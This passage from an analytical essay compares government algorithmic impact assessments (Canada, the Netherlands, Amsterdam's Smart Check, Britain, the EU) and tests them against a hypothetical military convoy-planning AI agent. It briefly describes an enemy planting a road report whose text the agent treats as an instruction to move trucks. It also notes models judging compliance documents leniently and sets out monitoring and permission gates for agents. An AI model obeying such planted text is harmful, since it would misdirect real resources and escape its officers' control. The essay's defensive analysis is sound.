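With the lower score, the system no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The team may have added an audit trail, but the score would have fallen just as far if someone had only ticked the box. The Secretariat tells departments to be ready to show documents on request, so the answers can be checked, but the score doesn't depend on a check. An American defence team can similarly lower its risk score by selecting a mitigation strategy.

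The deduction changes a project's level only if its raw score is near a boundary. A project with a raw score from about 86 to 99 can drop from level III to level II, but one with 110 points would stay at level III however many safeguards its team added. Teams near a boundary therefore have the most to gain from generous answers.

A bigger weakness is the rule that teams should choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about. But it rewards ignorance on risk questions, because a team that hasn't found out whether its system could cause lasting harm gets a lower risk score than a team that has found that it could.

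Departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before production, to check that the answers match what they built. Comparing the two versions would be an easy way to see whether a project changed in between. But the Secretariat only requires departments to publish the final results, so outsiders usually can't compare the two.

One published example is a machine-learning system that helps manage employment insurance work. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives it a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which puts it at level I. That may well be the right level, but it meant that the project needed no public notice and no peer review by an outside expert.

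There is little public evidence about how carefully departments answer. World Privacy Forum (2024) traced how the tool's questions and scoring changed, and reported that the officials in charge call it a work in progress. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges. The Secretariat's description of the tool omits the number of systems the directive covers, so counting the published assessments can't reveal how many are missing. The Pentagon's incomplete list of AI projects creates the same problem.

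### The Dutch assessment: a long conversation

The Dutch assessment involves a longer discussion and produces no score. Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. A team of lawyers, technical staff and managers works through 57 questions in four parts: why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and methods it uses, how staff will use the results, and which fundamental rights it affects. The team then judges whether the benefits justify the effect on those rights.

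Since 2022, the Dutch parliament has pressed the government to make such assessments mandatory, and the cabinet has said that all new high-risk government systems must have one. The evidence so far comes from organisations that volunteered.

In *FRAIA in action*, Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) describe 15 pilots with bodies including the tax authority, several cities and the Marechaussee, the Dutch military police. The standard format took five hours, usually over two or three days, with 3 to 20 people in a session. Participants who had doubted the tool were "always positively surprised afterwards". They liked hearing from colleagues in other fields, though many found the process slow and some questions irrelevant.

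Straatman and colleagues don't report how many algorithms changed. The Utrecht facilitators normally had no access to the completed forms, which makes such a count difficult. Almost all the organisations had also chosen an algorithm they had already built or deployed, so the easiest time to change it had passed. In some pilots the discussion raised ethical problems serious enough that the people responsible had to review the case. These reviews are the strongest sign of an effect, but their outcome is unknown. The organisations that volunteered probably also had less controversial systems than those that didn't.

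Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) later reviewed all 570 questions in ten completed assessments. These came from five organisations, out of dozens that the ministry had invited to share theirs. Four of the assessments had full, well-argued answers to the great majority of questions. The other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers.

The weak answers were often about things that matter to design:

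- In three of the ten assessments, it was unclear what problem the algorithm was meant to solve.
- Six didn't properly explain who would be responsible once the algorithm was finished.
- Some teams answered a question about the quality of their data by naming who checks it, without giving the result of the check.
- Teams often failed to show that the algorithm was necessary, mainly because they hadn't examined alternatives or mitigations.

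In the part on fundamental rights, 35% of answers were incomplete. Teams also tended to describe effects on their own organisation when asked about effects on citizens.

Blijden and colleagues warn that organisations can have a good discussion and still fill in the form poorly. All five organisations said the assessment had helped them start an ethical discussion, which they had rarely or never had before. That is a benefit, but it is also the easiest one to report. They also said the assessment has more impact on an algorithm still in development, while for one already in use it felt like overdue maintenance.

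The ministry released a revised version of the IAMA in February 2026. According to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), the revision draws on government experience and fits the EU's AI Act. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) still describes the IAMA as an instrument for discussion and decision-making.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

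Amsterdam combined the Dutch assessment with almost every other safeguard available. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators could ask for bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced, so being wrongly flagged could be very unpleasant. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

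The team chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect and left out gender, nationality and age. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, lists the fundamental rights assessment, a data protection assessment and several other reviews. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's own data protection bodies gave their approval.

Comments from the Participation Council, a group of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, led the city to use fewer variables and drop age, so consultation had a level 3 effect. But the city continued the experiment after the council wrote in March 2022 that all of it should stop. The council considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

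The team then tested the model on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they automate a task. The pattern of wrongful flags changed from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals; women |
| First model | Non-Dutch nationals, especially non-Western ones; men |
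| Corrected model, before launch | Little difference by nationality; men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch nationals; women |

The first model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the team corrected this by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. When the team retested the model, the gap had almost disappeared.

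Whether a model is fair also depends on the measure. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, so it looked biased against the non-Dutch. But of the people it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch had done nothing to justify an investigation. By that measure, it looked biased against the Dutch. If two groups differ in how often an investigation is justified, a correction that closes one gap will generally widen another. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That was reasonable, but it was a moral choice. The correction also made the model less fair to full-time parents.

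In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding those who deserved investigation. Part of the reason is probably that the cut-off was too low, since more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model's bias had also reversed, which is harder to explain, and it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

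Some of that gap could be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large around 15% of the time. If it had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, that probability would be about 3%. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted perhaps another year to work on it, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

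### Did the assessment or the live test stop it?

The live pilot changed the outcome. By then, the city had completed its assessments, received its approvals and apparently fixed the bias. Without the pilot, it would have had extensive documentation supporting a system that didn't work. Groot Wassink said afterwards that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm whose pilot had shown "enormous bias".

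The assessments may still have helped, because a live test reveals bias only if somebody measures it. Rotterdam used a similar model and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam decided before its pilot to measure bias, and the team knew the project would be cancelled if they couldn't correct any bias they found. In its register entry, the city mentions both the assessments and the plan to monitor the pilot, but does not say that one led to the other.

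Fear of scandal is another plausible cause. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Groot Wassink also spoke of the criticism he would have faced. A city with the same fear might have run the same tests without any fundamental rights assessment.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, says that Amsterdam used every tool the field recommends and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". The Participation Council had reached the same conclusion 20 months before the city stopped. But it objected mainly to screening applicants this way at all, and a successful pilot would not have answered that objection.

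Stopping was not clearly fairer either, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called it "a bit like no decision".

### Britain: records for the public

The British government's algorithmic transparency records are instead meant for disclosure. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government bodies to publish a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. They need one only when the tool reaches a pilot or full use, after the team has made most of the important design choices. The policy covers the Ministry of Defence, but departments can leave out details that would endanger national security.

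The requirement dates from February 2024. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to comply, told Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting doesn't mean teams will send in their records immediately. Government Digital Service reports that departments had published just over 70 records by May 2025. They then published records for the rest of the tools they had identified by March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* put the total at 125 records in April 2026.

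In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated whether the records improve public understanding and trust. That is a sensible test of a disclosure tool, but it can't show whether having to describe an algorithm led a department to change it. Publication could have that effect, since a manager might rather drop an embarrassing variable than explain it.

Public records also go out of date. In September 2025, almost two years after Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check, Amsterdam's entry still said that the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process and was better at choosing whom to investigate. The entry marked the system as out of use but did not mention that the pilot had contradicted both claims.

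### The European duty, now delayed

The EU's AI Act will require public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use certain high-risk systems. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Public bodies will therefore probably have to start in December 2027.

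According to Blijden and colleagues, an organisation must describe in the assessment how, how long and how often it will use the system, whom the system could affect and what specific harm it could do them. The organisation must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The organisation that uses the system must carry out the assessment, and it has often bought the system from someone else. A city can decide not to use a product, or to use it for fewer decisions, but it may be unable to retrain the model. The assessment is therefore more likely to narrow the use of a system than to change its design. The requirement won't apply to the surveillance drone, because the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

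### What legal force adds

The clearest benefit of making assessments mandatory is that they reach more teams. Optional toolkits mostly reach teams that are already willing to use them, like the technical team in the European city that turned workshop ideas into tasks. British departments published many more records once they had a deadline and officials who followed up.

A legal requirement might also improve the answers. European data protection law has long required privacy assessments in certain cases. Blijden and colleagues received six of these along with the ten Dutch rights assessments, and all six were reasonable to excellent. But the privacy assessments also benefited from regulators' guidance and staff who knew the subject, while most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer. A thorough privacy assessment sometimes accompanied a careless rights assessment of the same system,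 so a new legal duty will probably achieve little until organisations have similar expertise in human rights.

Canada's rules tie the score to a specific feature of the system, which none of the defence toolkits does. If a high score means that a person must make the final decision, the team has to design for that person even if nobody on the team cares about ethics. The rule therefore produces a level 3 effect, but it also gives a team that wants full automation a reason to find one more mitigation point.

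None of these rules can ensure that the answers are true. Canada could easily reduce the problem by granting the 15% deduction only after a reviewer has seen evidence for the mitigation answers, and by publishing the first version of each assessment beside the last. For a system like Smart Check, it would be more valuable to require a live trial, with the measure of bias, the acceptable limit and the number of cases fixed in advance.

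## Do toolkits hold up when the system is a general-purpose model?

Amsterdam could test Smart Check on live cases because the model did only one job. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks that its developer never individually specified, so deciding what a trial should cover is much harder. It is harder still for an agent, which is a general-purpose model set up to take a series of actions with software tools and little step-by-step direction.

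The older toolkits assume that a system has a known purpose and a setting the team can describe. They also assume that the team controls the design, that the system stays the same between reviews, and that someone can list the ways it might fail. A drone with a vehicle classifier fits these assumptions fairly well. A language model may fit them when the team fills in the form, but it probably won't fit them for long.

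### A planning assistant, from January to October

Suppose an army brigade buys access to a commercial language model and sets it up as an assistant for planning supply convoys. In January the assistant reads road reports and drafts a plan, then an officer checks the plan and types the orders herself. In its risk register, the team lists the purpose as "drafting convoy plans" and rates most risks as low, because a person checks each plan before orders go out.

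The assistant's purpose is the first thing to change. By March, staff are pasting in medical notes to ask which drivers are fit for duty, and one sergeant uses the assistant to draft performance reviews. Staff can give it a new job by typing one sentence, whereas an engineer would have had to retrain the drone's classifier, and somebody would have noticed.

In June the brigade moves to another country, where the road reports come from local informants in a language that nobody on the original team reads. The assistant's plans look as fluent as before, so the officer can't tell from them that the assistant knows little about the local bridges.

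She does notice that the assistant keeps sending convoys through a town on market day. The team can't retrain the model that produced this pattern, because the model belongs to the supplier. The team can still rewrite the assistant's instructions, limit the documents it reads and add a separate check on routes, so it keeps some control over the design.

In January, the team tried the assistant on 299 invented convoy problems and found no dangerous routes, enough to claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time on problems like those. In August, the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. The January result applies only to the old version, and the team can't safely assume the new one will do as well. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, warn that small changes to a model's input can produce chaotic changes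 in its output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee its behaviour. The team can repeat all 299 problems overnight if software can check the routes, but if an officer has to spend 15 minutes reading each plan, every update takes about 75 hours of her time.

Then in October the brigade connects the assistant to its live systems so it can assign trucks, order fuel and message drivers. If it has 12 possible actions and a typical job takes ten steps, there are 12¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 62 billion. Testing them all at one per second would take almost 2,000 years. Most are harmless or silly, but a harmful sequence can consist entirely of steps that look reasonable. For example, the assistant might find a shortage of trucks, spot two standing idle, and send them off with ammunition, when they were being kept free in case a field hospital needed them.

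Live access also makes old risks worse. An enemy could plant a road report containing text that the model treats as an instruction. In January this would have produced a strange draft, which the officer might have caught, but in October the model would act on the instruction by moving trucks.

This is partly a matter of degree, because companies found new uses for Athena AI too. The British directive already requires teams to reassess a system after a material change in its scope. That rule would probably prompt a reassessment in October, because somebody had to issue the assistant with a login. It is much less likely to prompt one after what the sergeant did in March, or after a supplier's update in August that nobody in the brigade requested.

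The last assumption is also easier to repair than it seems from the 62 billion sequences, because a register can list bad outcomes instead of paths. One row that reads "the assistant moves a vehicle assigned to a hospital" covers every sequence that ends that way, and a software rule that blocks such moves without an officer's approval applies to all of them. Listing bad outcomes is still difficult, but people have more practice at it than at listing paths.

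### What the generative AI toolkit changed

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released a generative AI version of its toolkit on 11 December 2024, about 13 months after the original. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the new version puts into practice a departmental memorandum on governing generative AI. It keeps the original's structure and much of its content, with new or modified questions and 33 additional tools.

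The most useful change is probably a prescreening guide that helps a team decide whether generative AI is the right technology. For the brigade, it might be right for only part of the job. A language model is good at summarising messy road reports, but an ordinary route-finding program gives the same answer each time and an engineer can inspect how it works. Splitting the job this way would take almost no extra effort and would remove some hazards altogether, which is a level 3 effect.

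The toolkit leaves much to the user. It still follows the stages of product development in order, but the supplier did most of the convoy assistant's development before the brigade had heard of it. Questions about training data therefore go to people who may be unable to answer them, a problem the Air Force reported to GAO with its own suppliers' models. The user also has to realise that connecting the assistant to live systems is a reason to start the questions again, because the prescreening answer for drafting plans does not establish whether the same model should be sending orders. CDAO's announcement does not mention agents.

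Kapusta and colleagues propose a framework that suits agents better, though it is not a rule. A team using it must build an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". The team must also pass explicit approval gates and follow a plan for keeping that claim true after the system enters service.

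For a general-purpose model, the phrase about scope matters most, because the model has no natural scope and the brigade has to define one, for example "drafts convoy plans in English for an officer who issues the orders". Under that wording, the claim lapsed in June, when reports began arriving in another language, and again in October. Kapusta and colleagues also want teams to revalidate a system periodically or after particular events, and either would help here.

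They also worry about specialists who each work through a separate checklist. In their example, penetration testers look for familiar software flaws while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, and neither group asks whether a manipulated sensor reading could make the robot move dangerously. The planted road report could go unnoticed in the same way. The security team would check who can log in, the ethics team would check what happens to the medical notes, and each might reasonably assume that the other was checking road reports. The framework's weakness is that it leaves the choice of risk assessment method to the developer, who could use a poor method and still produce well-organised documentation.

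Other official guidance has been more general. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security calls for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. This is a firmer commitment to testing than the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, but it does not specify when a brigade should repeat a test. GAO found that the Pentagon's AI policy staff were using policy "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare AI use cases with existing policy to look for gaps. An agent with a login would be a good case to try, since many rules about issuing orders were presumably written for people.

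### How quickly a register goes out of date

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. An earlier estimate of the long-run doubling time was six to seven months.

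If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. The table applies this to some review intervals that defence organisations use.

| Time between reviews | Example | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Athena AI's ethical and legal framework | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | British boards' statements of ethical assurance | 10 times | 3.3 times |
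| 24 months | The longest gap allowed between reviews of the British directive | 102 times | 11 times |

The 102 figure isn't a forecast, because it assumes that the current pace holds for two more years. The six-month figure depends much less on that assumption, and it also seems fairly robust to errors in the underlying measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the doubling time, in either direction, would put growth over six months between about 2.9 and 3.6 times.

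Estimates of individual horizons are much less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift these estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A ministry that wrote "reassess when the horizon passes eight hours" into its rules could reassess months too early or too late.

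The measure is also easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work alone for two hours, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear success criteria, unlike convoy planning. METR (2026) reports that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and that they were 40 to 100 times lower when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If the brigade's supply software is old and the assistant has to click through its menus, the published horizon would greatly overstate what the assistant can do.

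Equal multiples of a time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relationship is more regular above half an hour, so this unevenness affects the history of the trend more than it affects today's models.

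Naam (2026) makes a broader complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind the benchmark. Naam argues that the internal horizons are growing much more slowly, which would mean that the gap is widening and that the tenfold annual growth overstates progress on real work.

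This implies less about ethical risk than the steep curve suggests. A model whose horizon has tripled isn't three times as dangerous, and it may well send fewer convoys down the wrong road. What the brigade has allowed the model to do matters more, because a weak model with authority over the trucks can do more harm than a strong one that only writes drafts.

As the model's abilities grow, though, a risk the team rated as low because the model couldn't do a task may need a new rating. In January, somebody might have written that the assistant was unlikely to combine rosters, fuel records and messages to work out where a particular soldier sleeps. That may have been true then, but an update could change it. An entry like this needs a date and the name of the model the team tested, and somebody should try the task again after each update.

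People are also tempted to give more capable models longer jobs with fewer checks. If the assistant gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. METR says that some tasks aren't worth automating unless a model succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a time horizon measured at a 50% success rate is of limited use for them.

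### Who designs the assistant?

The drone team could change its classifier, its camera and its training images. The brigade controls much less, because the company that trained the model makes many of the decisions that shape the assistant's behaviour. Training determines, for instance, whether the assistant tends to question a strange order or carry it out. The company may also publish a usage policy listing what customers may not do with the model, and it can refuse to release a model or limit who gets it.

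The buyer has a different kind of power, because it chooses which model to purchase and can write conditions into the contract. But officials who never meet the brigade's team will probably settle those terms for the whole department.

These two powers came into conflict in February 2026, when Anthropic insisted during contract negotiations that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens, according to Klare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. He declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, although many federal agencies kept using Claude in some capacity. By September the dispute was in federal court.

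The government then wrote its position into the June memorandum. Klare reports that the memorandum allows agencies to terminate contracts with suppliers that have repeatedly acted inconsistently with the administration's policy. It also bans the use of advanced AI for surveillance of US citizens, but only when the surveillance is unauthorised or unlawful, so the ban is narrower than the surveillance limit that Anthropic wanted.

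The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a commander can't plan an operation around software whose supplier might object halfway through. But the supplier often knows best what its model gets wrong.

A supplier's limits on how its model is used can be technical or moral. "This model is not reliable enough to choose targets" is a technical limit, which a sensible army would want to know about. "No model should choose targets" is a moral position, and it is less obvious why a supplier should decide that for an elected government. A usage policy can express either one in the same words. A buyer that demands models without such limits, as the Pentagon does with its "any lawful use" clause, therefore risks losing the technical warnings too, unless it asks for them separately in the contract.

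The dispute has practical consequences for the brigade. Suppose its register lists misuse for surveillance, with the treatment "the supplier's policy forbids this". If the department negotiates that policy away, the brigade loses the mitigation without having changed anything itself. If the department drops the supplier instead, the brigade gets a different model and has to repeat every test.

Some developers also publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a pause. These resemble gates, except that the company writes the condition and usually decides whether it has met it. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and that it based this on its expectations of future models. Earlier that month, a METR study had suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of progress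 at the company. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the study as heavily redacted, so outsiders can read the conclusion but not most of the evidence for it.

A company's restraint can also be short-lived. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in computer code that attackers could exploit. Klare reports that the company and the administration at first tried to restrict access, but experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would soon have them. A presidential order of 2 June authorises the National Security Agency to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and to set up a process for developers to voluntarily submit such models for review before release.

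None of these thresholds would help the field hospital. They cover extreme dangers such as large cyberattacks, and a model far below all of them can still send the hospital's trucks away. A brigade that enters "low risk" in its own register because it read "below threshold" in a supplier's report has misunderstood what the supplier measured.

### When a model fills in the form

The same models can also write the assessment, and some tools use them to prompt the person doing the work. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people writing instructions for a language model. As the user types, a symbol warns of possible risks. Clicking it brings up related news stories and a model-generated list of possible uses and harms. The user can also explore and edit a map of who might be affected on another screen. For the convoy assistant, the warning would appear while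 somebody was still drafting its instructions, which is better than raising the risks in a workshop three months later.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) starts with evidence that people document model risks poorly without help. Of the 450,000 model cards in the study, only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had copied their risk section word for word from a set of 2,672 originals. The tool searches those originals and 649 reports of real incidents, then drafts a risk report for a given model and use.

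In a preliminary study, 50 developers had to argue for adopting an AI model in a hiring application, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card. In the final study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for a media task. With RiskRAG, they gave better arguments for their choice and decided more cautiously. Choosing a model is a design decision, so this comes closer to level 3 than most laboratory results, although participants didn't face the consequences of their choice. Because the comparison was with a standard model card, the result shows that a generated report can beat a poor document, but not how it would compare with an afternoon of careful thought.

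*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches a proposed product against 2,034 recorded AI incidents to find past failures that might happen again. Its ranking beat a generic one in 86.2% of comparisons, but a language model judged those comparisons, and a language model had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking. The researchers checked a sample against human judgements. Then 21 people familiar with AI tried the system, and their accounts suggested that they considered a broader range of risks. However, there was no control group, and the participants assessed their own changes.

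Their criticisms may be the most valuable result. The original system compared products on eight features, such as the type of technology and the industry. The participants' feedback led to 13 more, including some that are central to an ethical assessment, such as which vulnerable groups a failure would affect, what safeguards already exist and whether anyone could feasibly reduce the harm. Tang and colleagues report that the expanded version won 91.4% of comparisons, but the revised criteria for those comparisons also drew on the participants' comments, so an improvement was to be expected.

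The incident records also suggest how quickly knowledge becomes outdated. The collection gained 346 incidents over the 18 months to October 2024 and another 1,688 over the next 20 months. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, but a team that last consulted the records in late 2024 would have seen only about a sixth of what is there now. A model can reread the whole collection every month, which no ethics officer will do.

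In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) reviewed eight studies of tools for AI impact assessment and found that every tool supported individuals and overlooked how teams work together. They then ran ten workshops with 54 participants, comparing teams with and without help from AI. The help improved both the assessments and the participants' experience when teams assessed a chatbot companion, but it did little to improve the quality of assessments of a system that allocates donated kidneys.

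The researchers suspect that current AI has less to offer where deep expertise matters. That may be right, but the two systems also differ in how much harm they can do, and a study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. If they are right, AI would also have less to offer in defence, because deciding which trucks a field hospital can spare is much more like allocating kidneys than like designing a companion. Participants used the AI less when coming up with ideas than when sorting them and choosing mitigations. Govers and colleagues recommend that it offer only hints in the early stage, and only when a team gets stuck.

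Models can both write compliance documents and assess them. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), ten models judged whether 120 excerpts of technical documentation complied with the EU's AI Act. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were within one point of the human experts' median in all but seven cases. Some models were more lenient than the experts, even though the researchers had worded the instructions to discourage flattery. Today's models may do better. But both the models and the experts assessed only the documents, so a well-written description of a safeguard that nobody built could have fooled either.

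One model can now write an assessment and another can approve it without any person thinking about the system. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are two of the skills an ethical assessment needs most, since someone has to devise a revealing test and weigh conflicting reasons. The gap could close quickly, but a ministry buying assessment software this year should assume it exists.

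The larger loss is that a completed form becomes weaker evidence that the team deliberated. A detailed answer used to take effort, so it was a fair sign that somebody had thought about the question. Suppose half of all teams deliberate seriously, and 80% of those teams produce a full, specific assessment, compared with 20% of the others. A reader who sees such an assessment can be 80% sure that the team deliberated. If every team has a language model, and 95% of the serious teams and 90% of the rest now produce such assessments, the reader can be only 51% sure, barely above the 50% they would assume without reading it.

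The forms were never a very reliable sign. People had copied nearly all the risk sections in those model cards without help from AI, and data scientists in the fieldwork filled in templates after the fact to satisfy clients. A generated list of specific risks is better than a pasted paragraph for the people the system might hurt. Without such a list, the convoy team might never have thought of the planted road report.

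It makes sense to use the models for coverage and to look elsewhere for signs of deliberation. The team could spend its first half hour writing its own list, then ask a model what it missed, and record the two lists separately in the risk register. That order follows the advice of Govers and colleagues, and it also lets a reviewer see what the team knew without help. A reviewer could also ask the owner of a serious risk two or three questions in person, since an owner who has never read the entry will usually struggle to answer them.

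A team can use only so much coverage. If a model lists 200 risks and the team gives each of them ten minutes, the meeting lasts more than 33 hours. Somebody has to decide which risks to ignore, and that decision should be recorded too.

### The parts that still work

Named owners matter more with a general-purpose model because so many changes come from outside the team. The owner of the convoy assistant needs the authority to switch it off, and the supplier, the contracts office and whoever issues logins must all be required to tell her what they change. She doesn't need to understand how the supplier trained it.

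Gates also still work, and they can be stronger with agents. A gate on a form depends on someone respecting it, but an assistant without a login can't move a truck even if someone ignores the form. The brigade could grant permissions one at a time, starting with actions that are easy to undo, perhaps ordering fuel. Anything involving the hospital's vehicles could always require an officer's approval.

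A calendar is a poor trigger for reviewing a system like this, given how much can change in six months. Events work better:

| What changes | What the owner requires before work continues |
|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new version | The team reruns its convoy problems, including those where an earlier version failed. |
| The assistant gets a new permission | The team runs a live trial with a cap on how many trucks the assistant can move. |
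| Staff find a new use for it | The owner allows it, with tests to match, or blocks it. |
| The contract or usage policy changes | The team checks which register entries relied on the old terms. |

The third row is the hardest to enforce, because staff may not realise they have found a new use. Reading a sample of their requests each month would help, provided they know about it.

Testing a system where it will be used is probably the most valuable part of the toolkits to keep. Smart Check's bias reversed between the laboratory and the live pilot, even though that model did only one thing. Averages are an especially poor guide to general-purpose models. METR looked at one agent's results on tasks of roughly the length it could complete half the time. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A brigade can't tell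 from a published score which of these groups its convoy planning falls into. It has to test the agent on that work, with its own road reports and tired officers checking the plans.

Monitoring an agent is hard because it takes so many actions. Suppose the assistant takes 400 actions a day and one in a thousand is harmful. An officer who checks 20 random actions a day will find her first harmful one after about 50 days on average, by which time the assistant will have taken about 20 harmful actions. She would do better to check every action that is difficult to reverse and sample the others. Another model could help sort the log, though it may miss some of the same problems the assistant does. The drivers and the hospital staff also need a quick way to report a missing truck, since they will often know before anyone reading the log.
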